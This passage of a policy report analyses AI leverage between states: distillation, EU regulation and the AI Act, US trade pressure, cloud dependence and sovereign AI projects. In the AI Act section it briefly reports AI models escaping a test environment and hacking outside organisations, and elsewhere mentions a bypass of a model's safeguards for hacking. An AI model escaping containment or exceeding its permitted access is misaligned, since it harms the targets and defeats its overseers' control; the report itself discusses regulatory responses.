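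A student model has to be fairly large to keep most of its teacher's ability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition, while its students scored 72.6 per cent with 32 billion parameters and 28.9 per cent with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer manage with several times less compute but probably does not make up for a tenfold shortage. If distillation cut the compute a Chinese developer needed to a quarter, the 16-fold American advantage in training compute mentioned earlier would in effect still be fourfold.

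The timing of China's progress also suggests that distillation was not the main cause. SCSP shows the American lead on an index of more than 50 tests shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025. Most of that decline came before the campaigns that the agencies date from late 2024. The lead then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while the campaigns were under way. This trend does not prove that distillation had little effect, because earlier copying may have gone unnoticed and the lead might have grown more without distillation.

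Directly testing how much distillation helps would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS says that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that one such experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It still considers distillation a major threat, partly because competitive companies would not put so much effort into something that did not help them. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Toner also doubts that it is the main reason. The evidence fits Toner's view better. Distillation helps developers stay close behind the leaders, but they still need capable engineers and a great deal of compute.

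### Why Washington cannot easily withhold the answers

American companies make most of the strongest models, but the models' answers are hard to use as a chokepoint because the companies earn their money by selling those answers to millions of customers, and a reseller can pass them on. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon's privacy promises may keep Anthropic from seeing the requests. CNAS also points out that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's skills into its own model, others can copy them from there.

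The agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers. That could make the copied data less useful, but a company that mistook a legitimate customer for a copier would be selling it a worse product. Developers could also keep their best models for selected customers, but they would lose sales. Pressure on Beijing has achieved little so far. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific, according to AsiaOne.

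### The countries that label data

Before a model can learn from many kinds of data, people have to label images, compare answers or mark harmful text. Companies have hired much of this workforce in Kenya, the Philippines, India and Venezuela. In 2021 Sama, an OpenAI contractor, paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label violent and abusive text, while its contracts with OpenAI set a rate of $12.50 an hour.

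Kenya has little leverage from data labelling because a company can send the same files to another country the same day. In March 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, abruptly stopped offering work to Kenyans. A Kenyan ban on labelling would have hurt Kenyan workers in much the same way.

The better-paid work now goes to specialists. Mercor, a Californian company that recruits doctors, lawyers and engineers to write and grade examples, said in October 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. Customers can switch suppliers, as Google reportedly began to do after Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, another data supplier, in June 2025. Expert data is also easy to steal. Toner describes how hackers took four terabytes from Mercor in 2026.

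### Synthetic data and simulated environments

No country's data yet meets Fishman's definition of a chokepoint. National health records come close to a monopoly, because only one government may hold them, but a drug company or AI developer can usually learn similar things from another country's patients. China's factory data could become harder to replace if robots depend on it, though Beijing has not yet used that data to demand anything.

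Synthetic data, which AI models generate for training, makes some scarce data less valuable. It works best where a computer can check the result. In mathematics and programming, a developer can have a model try a task thousands of times in a simulated environment and reward the attempts that succeed. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned only by playing against itself. It won all 100 games against an earlier version that had been trained on human games.

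This favours countries with plenty of compute, because the model has to make all those attempts. It also makes companies that build good environments valuable. CNAS considers China's industry for building them weak. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list environments bought from America among the sources of Chinese models' abilities. Washington could restrict such sales, but an environment is software, so a buyer could keep using any copy it already had.

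Simulation helps much less where nobody can write a reliable test of its output. A simulated patient cannot reveal an unknown side effect of a drug, and a model that performs poorly in a language cannot produce good training text in it. Countries with good medical records or rare-language archives will therefore still have data to sell. They can get more for this data by charging for supervised use on their own servers than by handing over a copy.

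## The European Union: market access and regulation

The European Union (EU) makes few advanced chips or leading AI models. Apart from ASML and its suppliers, it has little that an AI developer could not buy elsewhere. But it controls access to about 450 million fairly rich consumers, and it can require companies to obey its rules to sell to them. AI developers can respond by launching a product late in Europe, or not at all. Since 2025, the US government has also threatened tariffs over European digital rules.

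### How a market becomes leverage

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this kind of power in *The Brussels Effect*. In Patrin's (2021) summary, multinational companies comply with EU standards to keep their access to the market. Patrin used to travel regularly to Japan to brief manufacturers on new European laws.

A company that follows a European rule then has to decide whether to follow it elsewhere. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year in Europe alone and $70 million worldwide. If a separate European version costs another $80 million, the company saves money by following the rule everywhere. If a separate version costs only $10 million, the company will follow the rule in Europe alone, for $30 million in total. In that case, if it earns less than $30 million a year from Europe before these costs, it does better to stay out of the market.

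Apple has changed some products worldwide in response to EU rules and others only in the EU. In 2023 it gave the iPhone a USB-C charging port worldwide, more than a year before a European law required one, because making two designs would have been expensive. In 2024 it allowed rival app stores on iPhones only in the EU, which was possible because software can detect where a phone is.

EU rules also spread when other governments copy them. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from a Washington think tank whose supporters include large technology companies, objects that people in those countries have no say in the rules. Copying gives the EU influence, but it is weaker evidence of leverage, since a government may copy a law simply because it likes it.

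### Bradford's conditions applied to AI

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) sets out five conditions under which one jurisdiction's rules spread without a treaty. AI meets some of them better than others.

| Condition | How far AI meets it |
|---|---|
| A large market | Largely. Few developers would willingly give up Europe for good. |
| The capacity to regulate | Partly. The EU has an AI Office, but it is small beside the companies it supervises. |
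| The will to set strict rules | Less than in 2024. The EU has postponed some of its own rules. |
| Targets that cannot move away | Partly. Users stay in Europe, but developers can train and test models elsewhere. |
| Rules that companies cannot follow in one region only | For training, often. For product features, seldom. |

The last condition matters most. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer will rarely train a separate one for Europe, so a European rule about training or safety testing can affect the model that everyone uses. However, a developer can easily switch off a feature for European users, change their privacy settings or postpone their access. Bradford's theory works best for a company that must either comply with European rules or lose the market, but an AI developer can also wait six months to see whether the rules change.

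### The AI Act as it stands

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and AI systems built for particular uses. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, its developer has further duties, including risk assessment, security and incident reporting. The United States uses the same threshold to bar investment in Chinese models.

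These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, require changes and order a model off the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, the maximum is 15 per cent of a year's European revenue:

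3 per cent ÷ 0.20 = 15 per cent

That is a serious penalty but probably not enough to drive a profitable company out of the European market. An order to withdraw a model would cost the company more, but it would also take the model away from European users.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready, and the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The amendment did not delay enforcement against general-purpose models, so the Commission kept the powers that matter most to American developers.

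The Commission may soon use them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into the systems of three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

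Bloomberg reported in December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Some lawyers doubt that the Commission has a case, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment.

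The dispute will help determine how far Europe's leverage extends. If the Commission wins, a company that wants European customers will have to accept European supervision of experiments in California. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can regulate what developers sell but will have much less power over how they build it.

### What companies changed and what they withheld

| Product | What the company did | Main European law involved |
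|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | let users everywhere keep their chats out of training, 2023 | privacy law |
| Grok (X and xAI) | agreed not to train on posts collected from Europeans between May and August 2024 | privacy law |
| Bard (Google) | launched in the EU nearly four months late, 2023 | privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | launched in the EU five months late, 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
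| Llama 3.2 image models (Meta) | refused licences to people and companies based in the EU, 2024 | mainly privacy law |

OpenAI introduced the ChatGPT setting weeks after Italy blocked the service, which looks like the Brussels effect. But Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, said the company had been preparing it for months and that it was not a response to Italy.

The AI Act's effect is just as hard to isolate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary European code of practice in 2025 that commits them to assessing severe risks, while Meta refused to sign. A developer can't assess a model's risks for Europe alone, so the code should influence what these companies do everywhere. However, all three had published similar safety policies before they signed, and California passed its own law on frontier AI that September.

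Most of the delays were temporary, and none of those in the table resulted from the AI Act. Some companies also lose less than others by staying out of Europe. Apple could hold back its AI features and keep selling iPhones. A company that mainly sells access to a model loses European revenue every month it waits, and its customers can switch to a competitor. A threat to leave Europe is therefore less believable from OpenAI or Anthropic than from Apple or Meta.

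### American pressure on European rules

Bradford argued in 2012 that markets, other states and international institutions could do little to constrain Europe's regulatory power. The second Trump administration has tested that claim. Its main targets are two laws that apply to large technology companies in general. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the biggest platforms treat competitors, and the Digital Services Act deals with illegal content online.

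In July 2025 the EU accepted a 15 per cent limit on American tariffs on most of its goods, in a deal at Turnberry in Scotland. A month later Trump threatened countries that had digital taxes or regulations with further tariffs and with restrictions on American chip exports. The threat to chip exports tied European rules directly to an AI input that Europe can't replace, but Washington has not carried it out.

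The Commission continued to fine American companies. Fortune (2025) lists penalties that year of €500 million for Apple, €200 million for Meta, €2.95 billion for Google and €120 million for X. In November, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered to settle the dispute over steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU took a more "balanced approach" to digital regulation (Schild, 2025, *US Coercion and EU Responses*), but the EU did not accept.

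Washington then went beyond tariffs, and in December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. The Office named SAP, DHL and Mistral, among others, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the digital rules, from entering the United States. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on EU countries that planned new digital taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

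The dispute escalated in July, when the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. The next day, Trump announced an investigation under Section 301, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. *US launches trade probe into EU over big tech fines* (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026) reported that the Commission welcomed talks but said it would preserve its regulatory "autonomy".

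Two other DMA decisions may matter more for AI than the fine. The Commission had been working since January on how Google must open Android features to rival AI assistants and share search data with competitors. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called the measures a "de facto forced technology transfer". His description is hostile, but the measures clearly show the EU using market access to obtain something AI developers need.

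Washington was slow to act on Trump's announcement, and the USTR had not begun formal proceedings by 27 July (TrendForce, 2026). A new investigation would take months, although Trump could revive a dormant one into digital taxes from his first term (Transport Topics, *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*). In November the USTR proposed a 15 per cent tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). But that proposal came from an eight-month investigation into excess factory capacity in 16 economies (Stan, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*, 2026), so it is weak evidence that the US was punishing the EU for its digital rules.

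So far the EU has mostly given up measures it had not yet adopted. It promised in 2025 not to charge large websites for using telecoms networks, and reportedly dropped a planned digital levy. It also began talks about the DMA, which Greer said in April 2026 were happening "really for the first time ever" (ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026)). The delay to the high-risk rules also pleased Washington, but European companies wanted it too.

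The EU kept the DMA, the Digital Services Act and its power to fine AI developers, but American pressure may have made it more lenient. The DMA allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, while the July fine on Google was about 0.25 per cent of its parent company's 2025 revenue of roughly $400 billion. The Commission might have chosen a small fine anyway, so the amount alone does not show that American pressure reduced it.

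### Why the EU has not used its anti-coercion instrument

After China blocked trade with Lithuania in 2021, the EU created the anti-coercion instrument, a legal tool for resisting such pressure. The instrument, in force since December 2023, allows tariffs, export controls, limits on investment and intellectual property, and exclusion from the EU's market, according to DW's *Digital taxes put US-EU trade talks under pressure*. It could hurt American technology companies directly, unlike ordinary tariffs on goods. The Irish Times' *EU stands its ground on digital rules despite Trump warning* (2025) lists barring them from public contracts and banning royalty payments as examples.

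The EU has never used its Anti-Coercion Instrument. Under the instrument, the Commission first examines whether another country is trying to force a change in European policy. Member governments must then confirm this by a qualified majority, which takes at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The EU then negotiates with the other country and can impose countermeasures only if the negotiations fail.

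*Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a paper from the European trade-policy research group GTPO, argues that the EU struggles to respond to coercion because member governments must vote on whether it has taken place. The paper counts 27 cases of coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest affected only seven countries, so the targets always needed support from governments that had suffered little harm but might suffer from retaliation. The paper recommends that the Commission decide whether coercion has taken place and that member governments control the response.

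That reform would remove one obstacle, but fear of the American response is probably a bigger one. The EU depends on the United States for defence, AI chips and much of its cloud computing. It has also held back simpler retaliation, approving tariffs on €93 billion of American goods in 2025 and then suspending them. The law firm Steptoe suggests that the EU could use the instrument to restrict ASML's exports, though ASML gives Europe little leverage over the United States.

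The instrument may deter other countries even if the EU never uses it. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland, and President Emmanuel Macron of France called for the EU to use the instrument. Trump withdrew the threat four days later, but financial markets had fallen in the meantime and NATO had offered talks, so it is unclear how much the instrument contributed.

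### Do the rules cost Europe more than they gain?

Whether regulation is Europe's strongest asset depends on what else it has to bargain with. The EU has used its market to win concessions from China as well as from American companies. In October 2026, while the EU was preparing more trade restrictions, China agreed to moderate exports of hybrid cars and make its rare-earth licences more predictable, according to GTPO. But this agreement came from negotiations over trade in goods, so it does not show that strict AI rules would achieve as much.

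The argument against the EU's rules is that they hold back the companies that could give Europe other kinds of leverage. The best evidence comes from studies of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's 2018 privacy law. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found in 2022 that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. Demirer and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it raised the cost of data for European companies by about 20 per cent. Some of the lost apps may have been worthless or intrusive, but probably not all of them.

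The AI Act cannot explain most of Europe's lag in AI. American companies were far ahead before the EU adopted it in 2024, and its requirements for high-risk systems still do not apply. Britain is outside the Act, yet its private AI investment in 2024 was also tiny compared with America's. European companies also face expensive electricity and fragmented capital markets, which repealing the Act would not fix. The Act could still make the lag worse, because small developers have fewer customers over which to spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork.

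The Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* takes a position between the two. It argues that if the EU's influence fades, it will be because lawmakers became overconfident, not because the market stopped mattering. That argument would favour a few clear duties for the largest developers over long lists of requirements for everyone who uses AI. The 2026 amendment moved somewhat in that direction.

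A stronger European AI industry would also make the rules more effective. Today, if an American developer withholds its best model from Europe, customers there can turn to another American developer, which may have the same complaint about the rules, or to a Chinese one. If Mistral could offer a model nearly as good, the developer that withheld its own would risk losing those customers permanently, and the Commission would have less reason to relax the rules.

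## Clouds, models and trust in the supplier

A customer who rents computing or an AI model from a foreign company depends on that company every day, and indirectly on its government. American companies dominate cloud computing almost everywhere outside China. In Europe, local providers hold only about 15 per cent of the market, according to Synergy Research Group. Whether this dominance gives Washington influence or drives customers away depends largely on trust, meaning customers' estimate of how likely the supplier's government is to cut them off, spy on them or change the terms.

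### When a buyer stays and when it leaves

A buyer gains by staying with a foreign supplier as long as

yearly saving > yearly chance of a cut-off × cost of a cut-off

Suppose a government agency saves $10 million a year by using an American cloud instead of a local one, and a sudden cut-off would cost it $200 million. The agency should stay as long as it thinks the chance of a cut-off is below 5 per cent a year. One alarming incident could raise its estimate from 1 per cent to 6 and justify leaving, even if the service and its price had not changed. Fear of spying or of a sudden price rise would give it further reason to leave.

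The agency could also stay and keep a backup. If a backup costs $1 million a year and would cut the loss to $50 million, the agency can stay until the chance of a cut-off reaches 18 per cent:

($10 million − $1 million) ÷ $50 million = 18 per cent

The American company keeps the customer, so its market share hardly changes, but Washington can now threaten the customer with only a quarter of the original loss. Market share is therefore a poor measure of leverage over buyers who have prepared to leave.

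### What Washington offers

The US government wants other countries to get as much of their AI as possible from American companies. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, which it launched that October. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, cloud services, models, security and applications for uses such as health care. If the department selects a package, other agencies can support it with loans, guarantees and insurance against political risk. Export controls still apply to everything in the package.

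A package of chips, cloud services and models suits a country that has money but few engineers to fit the parts together. It also lets Washington make the kind of joint threat that Clayton and colleagues describe, because one order could stop all three. Woodward and Rogoyski advise buyers to insist on enforceable guarantees of continued supply.

The United States has also built a diplomatic group, Pax Silica, to secure the supply chain from minerals to models. It signed the group's declaration in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and 25 signatories had joined by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said at the Hudson Institute that Qatar and the UAE joined in January. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced in June that the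 EU had signed. A separate statement on wider access to AI has 35 signatories.

Members of Pax Silica have taken on few firm obligations. The *Pax Silica Declaration* opens with shared commitments to prosperity and economic security. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, critics mainly object that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean still defends it as the best-placed group of its kind.

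Pax Silica's clearest result so far is its growth in membership. Its practical projects include the PAX Pass and a "Foundry School", according to *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). Combs reports a plan to speed up pre-approved shipments of AI goods in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In November 2026, the United States, India and eight other countries agreed to treat protecting AI supply chains as a shared task (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). They set up five working groups but imposed no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

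### The court, the refinery and the cloud

European officials most often cite the case of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

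Microsoft disputes the common account that it cut off the court. Its president, Brad Smith, said it had never stopped or suspended services to the court itself. The company acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official and said it had been in contact with the court throughout. These statements are compatible with the official losing his email while his colleagues kept theirs. In October 2025, without waiting to see whether the sanctions would spread, the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government.

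Foreign sanctions can also reach a cloud customer indirectly, through its supplier. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Neither India nor the United States had joined the sanctions, but Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara within days because it also does business in Europe. Nayara was locked out of its email, and Microsoft restored the services after the refiner went to court in Delhi.

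The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. In June 2025 a French senator asked a Microsoft executive under oath to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. The executive said he could not, but that it had never happened. Storing data in Paris does not prevent such demands if the company that controls the data must obey American courts.

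### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an order restricting foreigners' use of Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

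Officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it for hacking. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor, known software flaws that other companies' models could also find. The company had an interest in getting its product back on sale. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note for clients, finds a factual basis for the worry that foreign military intelligence might misuse the models, but no precedent for a licence requirement that covers every foreign person worldwide.

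The order also treated access to a running model as an export, contrary to the Commerce Department's 2009 opinion on cloud computing. The Harvard Law Review calls the legal question unsettled. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Foreign customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. Washington had asked other governments for nothing, and Americans lost the models too, so the cutoff was not an attempt at coercion. It still gave foreign buyers reason to raise their estimate of the risk. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers in allied countries had no warning and usually no legal remedy. Customers who used the models through other companies' clouds lost them at the same moment, so buying one model from two clouds gave no protection.

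Membership of Pax Silica did not help either. When the European Commission signed the declaration, both models had been off for almost two weeks.

Some rivals advertised their independence at once. Lawfare reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, the next day and promoted it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and Japan's Sakana promised advanced capability without the risk of export controls. Lawfare sees all three as responses to the order, but the order can have affected only their timing and advertising, because training such models takes longer than a few days. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the episode damaged the United States' reputation as a reliable supplier and made open models more attractive.

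NCUSCR, an American organisation that promotes contact with China, reports that lawmakers and regulators were still considering licences and other limits on foreign access after the models returned. Other leading developers have reportedly let the US government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. Government approval could spare ordinary users another sudden shutdown, but it would also let Washington decide which foreign hospitals, banks and security agencies get the best models first.

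### What a downloaded Chinese model provides

Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. Once a buyer has downloaded one, neither the Chinese nor the US government can switch off the copy. If the model runs on the buyer's own computers, no data has to leave them. A Chinese developer's app, by contrast, can send users' data abroad, and South Korea's data protection authority investigated DeepSeek for doing so without proper safeguards.

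How much a buyer would lose by falling back on such a model depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results of hacking tests that British and American government testers ran on Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. On a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, and the strongest American models finished six or seven times. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would notice a smaller gap. For translation, summaries or routine programming, the gap may hardly matter.

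The buyer still needs hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100s before the model had done any work:

2,800 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 35

Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators. At the earlier price of $400,000 per eight-chip server, these would cost $3.2 million, which a ministry or a bank can afford but a small company cannot. Most small users therefore rent the model from a cloud company, which a government can order to stop offering it. The accelerators are also usually American, so a country that needs a US licence to buy them can't avoid US control by choosing a Chinese model. AEI, another Washington think tank, cites reports that a Chinese developer trained a strong model on Chinese chips, but China has few such chips to spare for export.

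Buyers can also lose access to new versions. China already regulates AI models, and Compliance Week argues that Beijing would need to add little to its rules to control whether their parameters leave the country. Existing copies would still work, but they would fall behind. The damage would be worst in fields such as cyber security, where attackers keep improving. For simpler work, the buyer's position improves with time, because models become easier to replace. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After two years, someone else could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing.

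Washington could restrict these models too. In July 2026, after reports that it might, 179 start-up founders and companies asked officials to keep existing open models available to Americans. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others defended open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products compete with open models, argued against them to officials. Woodward and Rogoyski advise buyers to keep their own copies of the parameters and own enough hardware to run the models, because a government can close a download site as easily as a cloud service.

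### How widely people use Chinese models

Chinese models accounted for 66 per cent of use on one routing platform in July 2026. This figure is often quoted as their share of all AI use. Like the OpenRouter data used earlier, however, it leaves out makers' own apps, and it also leaves out downloaded copies. Developers who use such a platform are often looking for the lowest price, so the figure shows that Chinese models are popular with one group of programmers rather than measuring their share of the world market.

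Other measures give lower or less direct results. Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. Downloads don't measure use, however, because a single download can serve a million people or none. In a survey of founders backed by the Californian investor Y Combinator, nearly half of the companies that replied ran most of their AI work on open-weight models, according to the July letter. These companies ran the models mostly through American providers or on their own hardware, so American cloud companies earned money from models that Chinese developers had released for free.

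Availability matters as well as price. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56 per cent of the market in Belarus and 43 per cent in Russia, where American services are restricted.

Adoption gives China less leverage than these shares might suggest, because Beijing cannot recall downloaded copies. The larger effect is on American leverage, since a free model that is nearly as good as American ones makes it easier to refuse an American demand, even for countries that continue to buy from American suppliers.

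### Buying independence

Many governments have responded by paying for "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that they have more control over. The following projects differ in what they protect.

| Country | What the project provides | Cost | Foreign parts that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | a separate Amazon cloud for European customers, run by staff in the EU | €7.8 billion pledged by Amazon up to 2040 | owner, software and chips |
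| Britain | twenty times more public computing by 2030, and support for British AI companies | £2 billion for computing and £500 million for companies | chips and access to the leading models |
| India | shared computing and models for Indian languages | about $1.14 billion | chips, much of the cloud and some of the capital |

The cloud Amazon opened in Brandenburg in January 2026 can keep running if its connection to the rest of Amazon fails, but American courts can still issue orders to its American parent. France has tried to deal with that problem by putting American technology under French control. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud software in French data centres and received the government's highest security certificate in December 2025. An American court has less power over S3NS than over an Amazon subsidiary, but S3NS would still need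 Google's updates over time.

Britain's public computing capacity grew tenfold in about a year, mainly because of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. It uses Nvidia chips and draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A British consortium is training a national model on Isambard-AI. This gives Britain a fallback, but British customers still lost access to Fable 5 in June, as did all other customers.

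Singh and Sengupta argue that India risks owning the inputs to AI without controlling the results. Developers have to correct, retrain and monitor a model for as long as people use it, and India has no coordinated system for this. If Indian developers rely on foreign tools and services for that work, an Indian model can gradually become dependent on foreign suppliers again.

Their planning model also suggests how far a country should go. It assumes that foreign links bring benefits that level off, while exposure to foreign pressure rises steadily with each link. The best degree of openness, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), is then

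openness = *b*/*c* − 1/*k*

Here *b* is the weight on the benefits, *c* is the cost of exposure and *k* measures how soon the benefits level off. With *b* at 0.4, *k* at 5 and *c* at 0.4, the best level is 0.8. If a loss of trust doubles *c*, the best level falls to 0.3. The country should cut all its links only if *c* rises fivefold. These values are illustrative, but they show why a frightened government might reasonably cut its foreign links sharply but still keep some.

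Almost no country can afford complete independence, since one gigawatt of data centre capacity costs nearly $40 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running existing models for a country's most sensitive work costs tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting one to the country's own language costs less than $10 million. This is the backup from the earlier example, and it probably provides more security per dollar than trying to train a frontier model.

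### Can sovereign projects deepen dependence?

CNAS found that about 70 per cent of the sovereign AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. On those figures, more than half of the projects rely on an American company, even though they are meant to increase independence. CNAS concludes that building national data centres to escape American clouds mostly shifts dependence from one American product to another.

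Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that companies selling "sovereign" clouds and models also get to define what the word means. They compare these deals with the twentieth-century oil concessions that gave American and British companies exclusive rights over land in the Middle East. The host countries earned income from their oil but had limited control over the industry. Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology the seller passes on and tracing what happens to the buyer's data.

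They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, since oil companies came to obtain a resource and AI companies come to sell one. The difference may leave AI buyers worse off. Oil-producing countries eventually nationalised their fields and could keep pumping. A government that seized a foreign company's AI data centre would own chips that age within about five years, and the supplier's government could refuse to license replacements.

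The criticism is strongest where a project replaces cloud services the country could cancel with a data centre that locks it in to one supplier. A government that rents from three cloud providers may have more freedom than one that has spent its whole budget on a single company's "AI factory". The criticism is weaker where the project trains local engineers or runs open models that work on several kinds of chip, because these make it easier to change supplier later.

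### The case for restraint

Clayton and colleagues argue that a dominant state can gain by credibly limiting its own coercion. In their account, large, specialised suppliers are cheap and good, so other countries buy from them and let their own alternatives decline, which makes those countries easy to coerce. When they notice this, each has a sensible reason to build a substitute. But each departure makes the shared system less valuable to those who remain, which gives them a reason to leave too. In the end the dominant state has less power and everyone is poorer.

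In the earlier cost model with *e* at 2, a buyer would accept a demand worth up to 19 times its normal cost from a supplier that controls 95 per cent of an input, but only about 5.7 times from one that controls 85 per cent. Suppose a state demands 19 in the first year and buyers respond by cutting its share to 85 per cent, so that it can get only 5.7 a year afterwards. If it had demanded 10 every year and buyers had stayed, it would have gained more in total by the fourth year. But if buyers needed five years to find alternatives, the state could demand 19 in each of those years, and demanding 10 a year would not produce a higher total until the sixteenth year.

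Restraint therefore matters most for products that customers can replace quickly. Many customers can switch AI models within weeks and clouds within a year or two, while China has spent years trying to replace ASML's machines. By this reasoning, Washington should be more careful about interrupting access to Fable than about withholding lithography equipment.

The main objection is that a powerful state can't make such a promise believable. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000, and in 2007 it said its next satellites would not be able to do this. Europe still built its own system, Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that assurances from a state that controls something the whole world needs are never fully credible. Distrust was not Europe's only reason for building Galileo, since it also wanted a space industry and better signals, but decades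 of alliance had not removed that distrust.

A supplier's promises give AI customers little protection. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. But a lawsuit can take years, and Anthropic obeyed the June order the same day. Clayton and colleagues suggest that a dominant state bind itself through international organisations, but no such body has power over American export controls.

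But restraint can be useful without being perfectly credible. The agency in the first example will stay if it thinks the risk of a cut-off is 4 per cent and leave if it thinks the risk is 6 per cent. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend published criteria, advance warning and exemptions for allies, which could lower the agency's estimate by that much even if some doubt remained. Washington could reassure allies further by letting their governments hold working copies of leading models. But it would then have much less to threaten them with, and spies would have more places to steal the models from.

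## What cross-country studies say about which inputs matter most

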